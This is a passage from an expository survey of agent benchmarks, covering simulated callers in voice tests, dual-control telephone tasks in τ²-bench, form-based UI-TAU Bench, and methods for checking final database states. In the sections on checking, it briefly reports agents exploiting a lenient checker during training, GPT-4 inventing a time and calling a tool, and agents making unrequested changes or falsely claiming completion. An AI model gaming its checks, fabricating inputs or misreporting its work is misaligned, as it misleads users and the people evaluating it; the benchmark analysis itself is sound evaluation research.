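Barres and colleagues credit the low error rate to the simulated phone, which the user can check instead of making up an answer. The phone may well reduce invented facts, though Gemma 26B still invented some. But it doesn't stop the user from volunteering true information. In 39.7 per cent of all telephone episodes in UserProxyBench, the agent passed and the simulated user broke its script. Taken together, the two studies most likely mean that simulated users in the telephone tasks usually let the agent finish the job, but often make it easier than the author intended.

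### A simulated caller

On a phone call, a simulated user also has to decide when to speak. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of the text tasks into calls for agents that can listen and talk at the same time. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The software divides the call into 200-millisecond slices, and both sides can speak in any of them.

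The caller normally waits for one second of silence before answering. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, a language model decides whether the caller has heard enough to interrupt and, in response to a separate prompt, whether the caller should murmur "mm-hmm". If the agent talks over the caller, the caller stops talking after a second. The voice services accept audio at any speed, so the conversation doesn't have to run in real time, and the testers can use a slower and more capable model to play the caller.

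The easier version of the test has two callers with American accents, a clear line and no interruptions. The realistic version has five callers, including a hurried man from Senegal with a French accent and a woman in her eighties whose grandson or neighbour usually handles such calls. It also adds street noise or television, a dog bark or car horn about once a minute, short gaps in the signal, coughs, and remarks such as "hold on" that the caller makes to someone else in the room.

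The script for voice calls makes the simulated user less forthcoming than in text. It tells the user to open vaguely, give one detail at a time and spell out names letter by letter. These general guidelines can clash with the private instruction for a particular task. One simulated customer, Mei Patel, has to mention two problems together at the start, while the guidelines tell her to begin with as little as possible. In the published example she mentions both, as the task requires, but a grader who looked only at the guidelines might count this as early disclosure.

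The first results for voice agents were poor. Agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31 and 51 per cent of the tasks on a clear line and between 26 and 38 per cent under realistic conditions, while GPT-5, working in text, completed 85 per cent. Ray and colleagues then added the difficulties one at a time in the shop tasks. Accents lowered the three agents' scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents ranged from one point for Google's agent to 18 for xAI's. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, so the researchers treat these figures as indicative.

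Two raters also reviewed 91 failed calls to see whether the agent or the simulated caller had made the first critical error. They blamed the caller for nine of 43 failures on the clear line (21 per cent) and five of 48 under realistic conditions (10 per cent). Ray and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect the agents, which seems fair for these calls. But the clear-line failures came from tasks that two text models had both passed, and the failures under realistic conditions came from tasks that most of the voice agents had passed on the clear line. Both selection rules would tend to exclude tasks in which the caller regularly makes mistakes with the script. And because the raters reviewed only failed calls, they couldn't find calls in which the caller's mistake had helped the agent.

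Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30 per cent, for an OpenAI model from August 2025, to 67 per cent, for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. By December 2026, Phonic 1.1 led Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses version 2.0 of the test, with 82.8 per cent, compared with 75.0 for Gemini 4 Live and 74.5 for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra.

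These figures should not be joined into one curve. Artificial Analysis had earlier measured the same Grok model at 52.1 per cent, 15 points below Sierra's figure, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article from deeplearning.ai. The simulated callers also differ within the December leaderboard. For the GPT-Live models, Artificial Analysis follows Sierra's default settings, which switch on real-time generation for the caller and give the agent extra instructions. The other models face the standard caller, so the scores behind Gemini 4 Live's half-point lead over GPT-Live-1 Astra come from different set-ups.

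## Letting the simulated user act on the shared system

In technical support, the customer has to do part of the work. If a phone has lost its signal, the agent can look up the account or lift a suspension, but only the customer can restart the phone or take out the SIM card. Barres and colleagues added the telephone company to τ²-bench to test agents under this dual control, which the shop and airline tasks lack.

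### Two players and one state

The agent's tools work on the telephone company's records, while the user's tools work almost entirely on the customer's phone. Each side sees the results of its own tool calls and the other side's messages. The agent never sees the phone's screen, so it knows only what the user reports about it.

Each side's actions can still affect the other. If the agent enables roaming for a line, the customer's phone can connect abroad. Some tasks require both sides to act in turn. When the company has suspended a line over an unpaid bill, the agent sends a payment request, and the customer checks it and pays. The agent then confirms that the records list the bill as paid and lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone.

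The original τ-bench had one decision-maker acting without seeing the whole situation. Barres and colleagues use a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which several players act and each has its own partial view. They define it as

(S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, R, U, M), where i is either the agent or the user.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the telephone company |
|---|---|---|
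| S | The complete state | The records, the phone and a log of everything so far |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to player i | A call to one of its own tools, or a message |
| Oᵢ | What player i can observe | The result of its own call, or the other player's message |
| T | How an action changes the state | Switching off airplane mode changes the phone's status |
| R | The reward for a state, from 0 to 1 | 1 if the phone has service again |
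| U | The instructions | The user's private instruction and the agent's policy |
| M | The possible messages | "Could you check whether your airplane mode is on?" |

The complete state combines the state of the world with the history of the episode, and the state of the world combines two databases:

S = S_world ⊗ S_history

S_world = S_db,agent ⊗ S_db,user

Only one player acts per turn. The transition function, T: S × A → S × O, takes the current state and an action and returns the next state and what the players observe. For example, when the user switches off airplane mode, the phone's status changes and the user sees a confirmation, but the agent doesn't know until the user mentions it. The reward function, R: S → [0, 1], depends only on the state, so the reward is the same whichever player brought that state about.

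The simulated user only follows its script, whereas all the players in a standard Dec-POMDP try to maximise the shared reward. A low reward therefore counts against the agent alone. Barres and colleagues also mention negotiating a subscription as a possible use of the framework. A single reward seems a poor fit for such a negotiation, since the customer and the company would want different outcomes.

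### A phone that the user can operate but not diagnose

The telephone company is tiny, with four customers, nine lines and five plans. Its agent has six tools that change the records and seven that read them. The user has more than twice as many, 15 that change something and 15 that only read. The user can look at the status bar, check the SIM card, run a speed test or see which permissions an app has. The user can also reseat the SIM card, reset the settings that connect the phone to the data network, disconnect a VPN or restart the phone. (The policy lists 14 actions of each kind on the phone. The tools for viewing and paying a payment request are presumably the other two.)

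A language model drafted the databases, the tools and tests for the tools, and the team corrected the code by hand until it passed. A language model also drafted the policy from the finished tasks and their solutions, so the agent's troubleshooting manual was made to fit the faults it will meet. The tasks test whether an agent can apply a manual when someone else has to carry out the steps. They are a much weaker test of whether it could find a fault the manual leaves out.

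Giving the simulated user tools creates a risk that it will solve the problem alone. GPT-4.1, which played the customers in the original experiments, could presumably identify airplane mode as a reason calls fail. If it checked the phone's settings and fixed the problem itself, the agent would pass without having helped. Barres and colleagues want the user to depend on the agent, and call this "complexity asymmetry". The user's tools return only what a person could read on a screen. In the guidelines, they instruct the simulated user to call a tool only when the agent asks, and to reply that it can manage only one action at a time if the agent requests several. The agent therefore has to decide what to check and in which order.

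Barres and colleagues attribute this control mostly to the environment. But the simulated user's tools include every fix it could need to make on the phone, and nothing in the phone stops it from applying them unasked. Only the guidelines prevent that, and they work only as long as the model playing the user follows them.

### Assembling a task from single faults

The simulated phone also lets a program generate tasks. Each building block of a task is one fault and consists of three sets of function calls. Initialisation functions create the fault, solution functions repair it, and assertion functions test whether the repair worked. The solution can use only tools that the agent or the user has, because otherwise they could not carry it out.

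The generator groups together faults that exclude one another or are alternatives to one another. To build a task, it takes at most one fault from each group and joins their lists of function calls. It then creates the faults, applies the solutions and checks that every assertion holds. It also checks that the task remains unsolved until the last fix is in place.

One of the published tasks combines two faults. John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours, and he will be satisfied when the status bar shows a signal. The initialisation functions switch on airplane mode and unseat the SIM card. In the solution, the user switches off airplane mode and reseats the card. The assertion checks that the phone's service status is "connected".

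| Fixes applied | Phone service | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No |
| Airplane mode off | None, because the SIM card is still loose | No |
| SIM card reseated | None, because airplane mode is still on | No |
| Both | Connected | Yes |

If one fix were enough, the program would count two faults in a task that really had one, so the number of faults would be a poor measure of difficulty.

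Barres and colleagues made 15 groups of faults covering three complaints: no service, mobile data that fails or is slow, and picture messages that won't send. The possible combinations give 2,285 tasks, and the researchers chose 114 of them to balance the complaints and the number of faults per task. About 45 per cent of the chosen tasks have two or three faults, and six have nine. The correct solution takes one to 12 actions, and the average is 2.3 for lost service, 4.3 for mobile data and 6.0 for picture messages.

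This method removes much of the labour of writing a task like Mei Davis's return by hand. A program can confirm that John Smith's two fixes restore his service, but not that his private instruction is clear or that a real customer would describe the problem that way. The 2,285 tasks are also less varied than they might seem, because they combine the same small set of faults in different ways. An agent that has learned to deal with each fault has seen most of what the generator can produce.

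### John Smith's call

In the published run of this task, the agent identifies John Smith by his phone number and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see any signal bars. John, the simulated user, calls a tool that displays the phone's network status. It shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is "invalid". John tells the agent that airplane mode is on and there are no signal bars, but he doesn't mention the SIM card, which the agent hadn't asked about.

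The agent asks him to switch off airplane mode. He does, but the status bar still shows no signal. The agent then asks him to check the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and has him take it out and put it back. The signal returns and he ends the conversation. The user has made both changes that solved the problem, while the agent's only tool call was to look up his account.

Barres and colleagues also ran the task with an agent that controlled the phone directly. It called the same network status tool and saw both faults in the first result. The agent working through John had to ask him another question to get information that was already on his screen.

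### What guiding a user cost in 2025

The original experiments, from June 2025, used four models as agents, with GPT-4.1 playing every user. Each agent attempted each task four times. As an agent, GPT-4.1 had a pass^1, or ordinary success rate, of 74 per cent in the shop, 56 per cent at the airline and 34 per cent at the telephone company. The other three agents did better at the telephone company, where the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached around 50 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent and OpenAI's o4-mini 42 per cent.

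To find out why the telephone tasks were so difficult, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini under two further conditions.

| Condition | Who operates the phone | What the agent has to work from |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The simulated user | The user's messages |
| No user | The agent | A ticket with the complaint and what would count as solving it |
| Given plan | The simulated user | The complete list of correct tool calls, for both sides |

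GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower in the normal condition than in the no-user condition, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Both models did better with a plan, and o4-mini gained more from it.

The team also tried a second version of the policy, with a more explicit workflow for each kind of problem. It helped slightly in the normal and no-user conditions, but it made both models worse when they were given a plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that a second set of directions confuses an agent that already has the right sequence of steps.

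Success fell as solutions got longer. In the normal condition, both models scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Working without a user raised scores by about 30 to 40 points on short tasks, but by less than 20 points on long ones. Agents working alone therefore still failed most of the long tasks, so having to talk to a user can't have been the only problem.

Picture message tasks were the hardest. An agent may have to restore service and then mobile data before dealing with the messaging app. These tasks also require the most actions on average, so the results don't show whether the subject or the length made them hard.

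### What the comparison isolates

Dual control seems to explain less than half of the 40-point gap between GPT-4.1's shop and telephone scores. If guiding a user lowered its telephone score by 18 points, it must have solved about 52 per cent of the telephone tasks without one. That is still 22 points below its shop score, even though it had to deal with a user in the shop. The most likely reason for this remaining gap is that troubleshooting was harder for this model than handling returns and exchanges.

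The 18- and 25-point differences are better evidence, because they come from the same tasks. Barres and colleagues attribute them to communication and coordination, but the two conditions also differ in what the agent is told. In John Smith's task, one agent gets a ticket with his name, his number, the symptom and the sign that will satisfy him. The other has to ask him for his details and may never hear what he would count as a solution. Giving both agents the same ticket would have made the comparison cleaner.

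The normal condition also includes the simulated user's mistakes, such as the premature transfer markers in the hand count described earlier. These mistakes can't affect an agent working alone, so some of the drop doesn't reflect the agent's ability. The experiment measures the total drop from working through this particular simulated user, and the agent's skill at explaining things is only one cause of it.

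τ²-bench doesn't test whether an agent can help a customer find a setting, because the simulated phone has no menus and one tool call turns on data roaming. Sierra's announcement of the benchmark says that telling a customer to turn on roaming isn't enough and that the agent has to make sure the customer knows how to find the setting, which is true of real customers. The personas make the simulation only a little more realistic in this respect. The retired librarian may not know what an APN is, and her questions may lengthen the conversation, but once she calls the tool that resets the APN settings, the phone resets them. Barres and colleagues name the gap between experts and novices as an important thing the test doesn't model.

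### Telephone scores in 2026

The telephone tasks no longer separate the best models. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 98.0 per cent without prompt tuning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. By November, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* were JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, both at 99.1 per cent, and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8. On 114 tasks, 99.1 per cent means one failure. Small, fast models now share the top of the ranking with much larger ones, and the order among them means very little.

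These scores also limit how many points an agent can still lose by having to guide a user. An agent that passes 99 per cent of the tasks with a user could gain at most one point by working alone, so the losses of 18 and 25 points apply only to the models of 2025. Such an agent can also handle long solutions. Ten of the 114 tasks have eight or nine faults, and an agent that fails only one task must have solved at least nine of those ten. The summary of τ²-bench for the ICML 2026 conference still says that "even the best current assistants" succeed on only 34 to 49 per cent, which was out of date well before the end of the year.

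The same scores suggest that the simulated user has improved. An agent can't reach 99 per cent unless the critical errors found in the 2025 hand count have become very rare, at least in the runs that produced the score.

Weaker models' scores still differ widely, so a developer of a small model can still learn something from the test. Wizwand's *Agentic Capability on tau^2-Bench Telecom*, a page that collects published results, has scores from March 2026 ranging from 22 per cent, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning switched off, to 89 per cent for Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro. K-EXAONE, also on the list, scored 74 per cent with reasoning and 59 per cent without.

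In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the telephone tasks in its overall index with the banking tasks from τ³-bench, to "better separate frontier models". Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80 per cent on the older domains, while GPT-5.5 led the banking tasks with 37.4 per cent. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks with a test of agents in business software, as part of a move towards private tasks that developers can't prepare for.

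Developers may have trained their agents on tasks of this kind before the test. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses dual-control episodes to train agents. An agent attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training makes the behaviour in the better ones more likely. Anyone can do the same with a public task generator, and an agent trained that way would meet kinds of faults in the test that it had already seen in training. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the developers of the top models did this, but the possibility is a reason not to read 99 per cent on these tasks as 99 per cent on technical support in general.

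### Looser and stricter uses of the idea

Since τ²-bench appeared, researchers have used "dual control" to mean different things. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) aims to cover the range between novice and expert by simulating users with varying knowledge of the subject. It also tests whether an agent adapts its answers to the kind of user it seems to have, in text and in speech. The paper defines dual control as both sides being able to take actions, but the protocol it describes is conversational: the user may correct the agent, ask for alternatives or add a new condition halfway through. A customer in the original τ-bench could do most of that. The telephone tasks in τ²-bench were new because the user could change something the agent couldn't reach.

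Other designers have deliberately given the user no tools. In Thinkingbox, a test of agents in business workflows described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), only the agent can change the system. The simulated user must copy names, dates and numbers exactly from the facts it has, and it can't end the conversation. The researchers use the same simulated user for every agent so that they can compare the agents fairly, and a user with fewer choices has fewer ways to affect the result. But because the user can't act on the system, the test can't include a job like John Smith's.

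### A form that the agent builds

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research introduced UI-TAU Bench in October 2026 in *When Interfaces Speak*. In this benchmark, the agent builds a form for the user's request, and the simulated user has to fill it in. If a customer wants to change a flight, an agent in a text conversation might ask about the date, then the cabin, then the bags. In UI-TAU Bench, the agent can look up the available flights and show them in a list, with controls for any other details it needs.

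The test has 1,000 tasks in ten domains, including hotels, bank accounts and medical appointments, and a smaller set of 300 for quicker comparisons. Each task starts from one correct action with all its details, such as which booking to change and to what. The request given to the agent leaves out some of these details, on average 4.9 per task in the smaller set, and the agent has to recover them from the database or from the user.

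An episode in the researchers' own system has three stages:

1. The agent searches the database with tools that can only read, for up to five turns.
2. A second model writes the code for a form. The simulated user operates the form, and its answers go back to the agent.
3. The agent may search for up to five more turns, then makes a single write action. The checker compares the whole database with the goal state.

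The simulated user acts only through the form and can't call the agent's tools or access the database. This is therefore not dual control in the sense of τ²-bench, where the user changes the phone directly. But unlike a user who types answers, this one can say only what the form allows. In one failed episode, the customer needed to select several items but the form accepted only one. In another, the form had the wrong cabin class and the customer couldn't change it. Both customers knew what they wanted but had no way to enter it. Across four models on the 300 tasks, unsuccessful use of the form accounted for 52.0 per cent of failures, and wrong details in the final action for 44.5 per cent.

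The models often failed. The researchers ran each task three times and reported pass@3, the share of tasks that succeed at least once in three runs, and the average over all runs. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 46.7 per cent and an average of 31.6 per cent. A model with only four billion parameters, trained by the researchers for this work, had a pass@3 of 58.0 per cent and an average of 36.0 per cent, up from 9.3 and 3.2 per cent before that training.

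Forms seem to help somewhat. Averaged over nine models, the researchers' system scored 4.5 points higher on pass@3 than smolagents, which talks to the user only in text. The two systems also differ in how they search and act, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the form. A second experiment comes closer to isolating it. The researchers kept each agent's initial search and replaced only the model that wrote the form with their trained one, then collected new answers and let the original agent finish the job. All five models tested improved, by 2.4 to 8.8 points on average. Opus 5 gained the most, rising from 31.6 to 40.3 per cent, so poorly built forms had been lowering its score considerably.

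The simulated user in this test is unusually capable. It receives the form's source code, a text description of the controls and the complete correct action, and it writes a small program to operate the form. A layout too confusing for a person to use may give it no trouble. It also appears to know details that a customer wouldn't, such as internal booking numbers, so a form that just asked for the booking number could work in the test and fail with real customers. The researchers describe it as a stand-in for a capable user and don't claim that it behaves like people in general.

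They also asked human reviewers to compare forms with text on 100 tasks. For each task, three reviewers saw the form and three saw the same information as text. The forms reduced the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. For 85 per cent of the tasks, most reviewers who saw the form found the wait for it acceptable. However, the researchers had chosen tasks whose forms had worked in all three runs, so the reviewers never had to deal with a form that lacked the option they needed.

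## Checking the final state: whole-state comparison and targeted assertions

UI-TAU Bench and τ²-bench both score the final state, but they check different amounts of it. In UI-TAU Bench, an agent passes only if the entire database equals the goal state. In τ²-bench's telephone company tasks, an agent passes if the customer's phone works again, whatever else has changed. The same work can therefore pass the second kind of check and fail the first if the agent fixes the problem but also leaves an unrelated change in the database.

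### Three ways to define a correct ending

Let s₀ be the state before the episode and s the state after it. For a whole-state comparison, the task's author prepares a set G of goal states, often with a single member. The agent passes if the final state belongs to the set:

W(s) = 1 if s ∈ G, and 0 otherwise

For targeted assertions, the author writes m conditions. Each condition has the value 1 if it holds in the final state and 0 if it doesn't, and the rest of the database makes no difference:

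A(s) = a₁(s) × a₂(s) × … × aₘ(s)

A combined check puts a limit on the rest. The checker works out Δ(s₀, s), the set of all changes between the two states, and the author specifies P, the set of changes the agent may make. The agent passes if every assertion holds and every change is permitted:

C(s₀, s) = A(s) if Δ(s₀, s) ⊆ P, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a customer wants to return a water bottle. The shop can refund her credit card or her gift card, and she doesn't mind which. The author of the whole-state comparison thought only of the credit card, so G has one member. The only targeted assertion checks that the shop has registered the bottle as returned. The combined check uses the same assertion and permits changes to this order's return and refund entries, whichever card is refunded.

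| Run | What the agent does | Customer served? | Whole state | Assertion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Registers the return and refunds the credit card | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Does the same, and changes her address unasked | No | Fail | Pass (false pass) | Fail |
| C | Registers the return and refunds the gift card | Yes | Fail (false fail) | Pass | Pass |
| D | Changes nothing and tells her it is done | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |

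The assertion passes the agent that changed her address, although her next parcel will go to the wrong place. The whole-state comparison fails the agent that refunded the gift card, although she was happy with it. All three checks catch the agent that did nothing, because none of them depends on what the agent says. (They would miss it in a task where the right outcome is to leave everything alone.)

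The combined check gives the correct result in every case here, but only because the author chose the permitted changes well. If P allowed a refund to any card in the shop's records, an agent that refunded a stranger would pass. The check would produce the false fail again if P allowed a refund only to the credit card.

The author could also repair the whole-state comparison by adding a second goal state for the gift card. That is easy with two cards, but the number of goal states multiplies with each additional choice. A trip with two acceptable cards, three acceptable flights and four acceptable seats has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 correct final databases, and the author would have to produce all of them. The combined check could in principle accept exactly the same 24 states, and the author could describe them with one rule.

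### Whole databases in τ-bench, assertions at the telephone company

Yao and colleagues chose whole-state comparison for τ-bench and wrote the private instructions so that one goal state would be enough. Under the published rule, the final database must be identical to the goal database. An agent may therefore act in any order that leads there, and an unwanted change of address makes it fail. Two later papers misdescribe this check. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) write in *ToolSandbox* that τ-bench requires the agent to match one predetermined sequence of actions. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) write in *Agent-Diff* that τ-bench doesn't check whether the agent accidentally changed unrelated records.

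Lu and colleagues also complain that τ-bench doesn't let an agent correct an error, which is a fairer criticism. The rule itself allows corrections, but the shop permits only one return or exchange per order, so an agent that carries out the wrong exchange can't get back to the goal state.

Barres and colleagues' τ²-bench offers task writers five kinds of check: comparing the final database with the expected one, testing conditions in the final state, testing whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, searching for facts the user needed, and looking for the correct actions in the trajectory. The telephone tasks, such as John Smith's, use only conditions on the final state.

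Assertions suit troubleshooting tasks because an agent can reasonably try fixes that turn out to be unnecessary. If it has the customer reset the phone's network settings before they find the loose SIM card, the phone may end up slightly different from the task's goal state. A whole-state comparison could then fail the agent even though the phone works just as well.

But the assertion about the phone's service also leaves the company's records unchecked. If the agent restored John Smith's signal but also enabled roaming on a second line he hadn't mentioned, his phone would work and the agent would pass, and he might learn about the roaming from his bill.

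Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute hosts, includes a reimplementation of the benchmark called *Tau2*, which describes the telephone tasks differently. In its description, the agent may have to make certain tool calls, and the final state has to match the desired one. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the code. The choice of check seems to have made little difference for GPT-5, which passed 93.9 per cent of the telephone tasks in the reimplementation (with a standard error of 2.3 points) and 95.8 per cent on Sierra's leaderboard.

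The reimplementation also covers the banking tasks from τ³-bench. For most of them, it replays the required actions to produce the goal state, then compares the resulting database with the agent's. For the rest, it checks only that the agent took the required actions.

### Searching for changes nobody asked for

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. Its databases have 101 tables and about 370,000 rows, according to *ProST* (2025), a study of small language models, and the checker tests the final state with several handwritten assertions. A few assertions can't cover every row. If an agent paid the right friend on Venmo but also deleted an unrelated email, an assertion about the payment would still hold. *One Success Isn't Reliability* notes that AppWorld therefore also checks for collateral changes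 while still accepting alternative solutions, which makes it a combined check in the terms used above.

Pysklo and colleagues built a more explicit version for copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their software records every table before and after the episode and sorts the differences into added, deleted and updated records. Each assertion describes an expected difference by its type, its table, the values of some fields and the number of records affected. The agent fails if any remaining difference involves a field that the author has not set the checker to ignore.

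One of their tasks asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis and then tag the properly filed copy. The expected differences are one deleted file and one new tag. If the agent also deletes a neighbouring file, no assertion accounts for the second deletion, and the agent fails even though it did everything the user asked.

Pysklo and colleagues report partial credit as well as the pass rate. An agent earns a point for each assertion that holds, but loses all its points for a task if it makes an unexpected change. The two measures can rank agents differently. On partial credit, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 and Gemini 3 Flash 73.8. But Gemini passed 67 per cent of the tasks outright and Grok only 52 per cent, which makes Gemini the better agent for a user who needs the whole job done.

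Thinkingbox, the test of business workflows, uses τ-bench's stricter method of comparing the whole database with one goal state. It then lists the differences field by field, so a developer can tell whether the agent entered a wrong value, left out a record or added an extra one. In 477 of its 507 tasks, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's final message, so an agent could do the work correctly, tell the user that it had failed, and still pass.

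A checker can find collateral changes only in the data it records. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents that operate old desktop programs, including software for dental practices. For a task such as updating a patient's phone number, the checker compares copies of the database from before and after the run and accepts only the intended change. More generally, the test allows no unexpected changes to monitored files, database rows or the state of the program, but it would miss damage to an unmonitored file.

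#### Failures that change nothing and failures that do damage

A single verdict of pass or fail treats an agent that does nothing like one that emails the wrong person. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *WorkBench*, separate the two. Their test gives an agent 26 tools and a complete office request, such as cancelling the next meeting with a colleague, and has no simulated user. The checker compares all five databases (calendar, email, website statistics, customers and projects) with a single goal state g, and an episode can end in three ways:

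| Final state | Result |
|---|---|
| s = g | Success |
| s ≠ g and s = s₀ | Failure without side effects |
| s ≠ g and s ≠ s₀ | Failure with side effects |

Agents with similar success rates can differ in how often they cause side effects. Among the newer models tested in *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), GPT-5.1 completed 60.0 per cent of the tasks and Mistral Medium 3.5 completed 61.4 per cent. But GPT-5.1 left side effects in 18.1 per cent of all tasks, compared with 30.4 per cent for Mistral Medium 3.5. An office would do better with GPT-5.1, despite its slightly lower success rate.

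By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 per cent of the tasks and left side effects in 1.9 per cent, while GPT-4 had managed 43 and 26 per cent in 2024. Side effects have become rare because agents seldom fail, but the remaining failures are more likely to have them. Fable 5 failed about 16 of 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had side effects, compared with fewer than half of GPT-4's failures (on the uncorrected version of the test). Styles and Miller's own figures therefore contradict their conclusion that the strongest agents now "fail almost entirely in harmless ways".

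These categories don't measure how bad the damage is. A meeting with a slightly wrong title and an email to the wrong person both count as side effects. In the water bottle example, the agent that refunded the gift card would leave a side effect that the customer welcomed. The agent that did nothing would count as harmless, although the customer now believes she has returned the bottle and may miss the deadline.

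### Checking the actions that lead to the final state

Some designers also check events during the episode. In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues specify events that must happen, called milestones, and events that must not, called minefields.

In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's mobile service is off. The agent has to discover this and fix it. The four milestones are:

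1. The settings database changes to show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent looks up the contact with the correct search, before or after turning on the service.
3. The agent then calls the messaging tool with the correct details.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

Two of these milestones are conditions on the state and the other two are tool calls. The checker compares every turn in the trajectory with every milestone and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then tries all the ways of matching turns to milestones that respect the required order, and keeps the match with the highest average. If score₊ is that average and score₋ is the corresponding figure for the minefields, the final score is:

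score = score₊ if score₋ = 0, and 0 otherwise

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks. In one, the agent needs the current time to calculate an interval but has no tool for getting it, so it should tell the user that it can't do the calculation. GPT-4 made up a time and called the tool that computes the interval. That call was a minefield, so GPT-4 scored zero. A checker that compared only databases would probably have missed the error, since computing an interval doesn't change a record.

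Turning average similarity scores into a success rate requires a threshold. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier study and counts every score above 0.55 as a success. This threshold is lenient. In a task with four milestones, an agent that fully met three and scored zero on the fourth would average 0.75 and pass, even if the fourth was the change the user had asked for.

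Meta's Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its checker, which *ARE* (2025) describes in detail, compares the agent's write actions with the smallest set of write actions that solves the task. The agent may read as much as it likes. The comparison has several steps:

1. The checker counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must equal those in the reference solution.
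2. It pairs each reference action with one of the agent's actions. Details such as the identifier of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent.
3. It checks the order, but only where one action depends on another. If A and B both depend on C, the agent may do C, A, B or C, B, A.
4. Where timing is part of the task, it checks that the agent acted within a set window.

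To test the checker, the researchers labelled 450 trajectories by hand as passes or failures. The checker agreed with 98 per cent of the labels. Of the trajectories it passed, 99 per cent were labelled as passes, and it passed 95 per cent of all those labelled as passes. A language model given the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt agreed with only 72 per cent of the labels, and nearly half of the trajectories it passed should have failed.

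These figures show that the checker applies its own rules accurately. They are weaker evidence that the rules are right, because the labels record the expected verdict, not whether the user would have been satisfied. The checker accepts only one set of write actions as correct, so an agent that sends the right message to the right person through the Messages app fails if the reference solution uses Chats. The gift card refund had the same problem, and the researchers avoid it as Yao and colleagues do, by wording the tasks to leave only one option.

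### Details that can reverse a verdict

A record often contains the time of its last update. If the reference solution ran yesterday and the agent acted today, two otherwise identical databases will differ in that field. Pysklo and colleagues let test writers tell the checker to ignore such fields. Identifiers that the system generates for new records need similar treatment. A test writer can describe a new meeting by its title, date and guests and leave its identifier unspecified.

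It isn't always obvious which fields to ignore. In 56 WorkBench tasks, the agent had to chart data from a certain date onward. The chart in the goal state ended on the last day with data, but some agents ended theirs a day later, on the current date. The charts were the same, but their filenames included the end date, so the checker failed the agents. The corrected version accepts both dates. Ignoring every date would go too far, since users usually care about the date of a meeting.

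Free text causes similar problems. In ten WorkBench tasks, the email text given to the agent had the characters "\n" in place of each line break. An agent that copied the text exactly failed because the goal state contained real line breaks. To allow for variation, Lu and colleagues accept text that loosely resembles the expected text, Pysklo and colleagues can look for a required phrase, and Gaia2 uses a language model to judge the text. Checkers that allow more variation are easier to fool. When the Gaia2 researchers used their checker to train agents, the agents learned to exploit it, and the researchers had to add a test of whether the agents' messages made sense at all. Where possible, it is safer to design tools that need no free text. For example, the return tool in τ-bench takes only identifiers for the order, the items and the payment method.

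Together, corrections like these can change a score considerably. Styles and Miller fixed their checker, several answers and some misleading instructions, and made the grading independent of order. GPT-4's success rate rose from 49 to 57 per cent without any change to the model.

#### How the checker gets the goal state

The code in τ-bench records a hash of the agent's database, then resets the database and runs the reference solution on it to produce the goal state. Its verdict is correct because it recorded the hash before the reset, but it doesn't restore the agent's database afterwards. A program that reads the database later to check the agent's work will get the reference solution's result instead.

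Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured how much this can distort scores. Chen's own software scored each episode a second time, after the conversation had ended, and recorded 4,194 correct databases in 4,320 episodes. Chen then replayed the agents' recorded actions on clean copies and found only 2,883 correct databases. The overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. Scores from τ-bench's own software don't have this fault, because that software uses only the first verdict.

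Barres and colleagues avoid the problem in τ²-bench by replaying both the agent's actions and the reference actions in fresh copies of the environment. Chen cites user reports of two difficulties with replaying. A tool whose output depends on the time may return a different result in the replay. And if a tool changes the database and then returns an error, the replay may not reproduce the state the agent left.

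A state check also requires tools that change the state. MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with medical records, has a write tool that reports success but changes no record. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that the maintainers chose and documented this behaviour, and that the grader relies on the message instead of the state. A whole-state comparison would be useless there, because the database stays the same whether or not the agent attempts the task.

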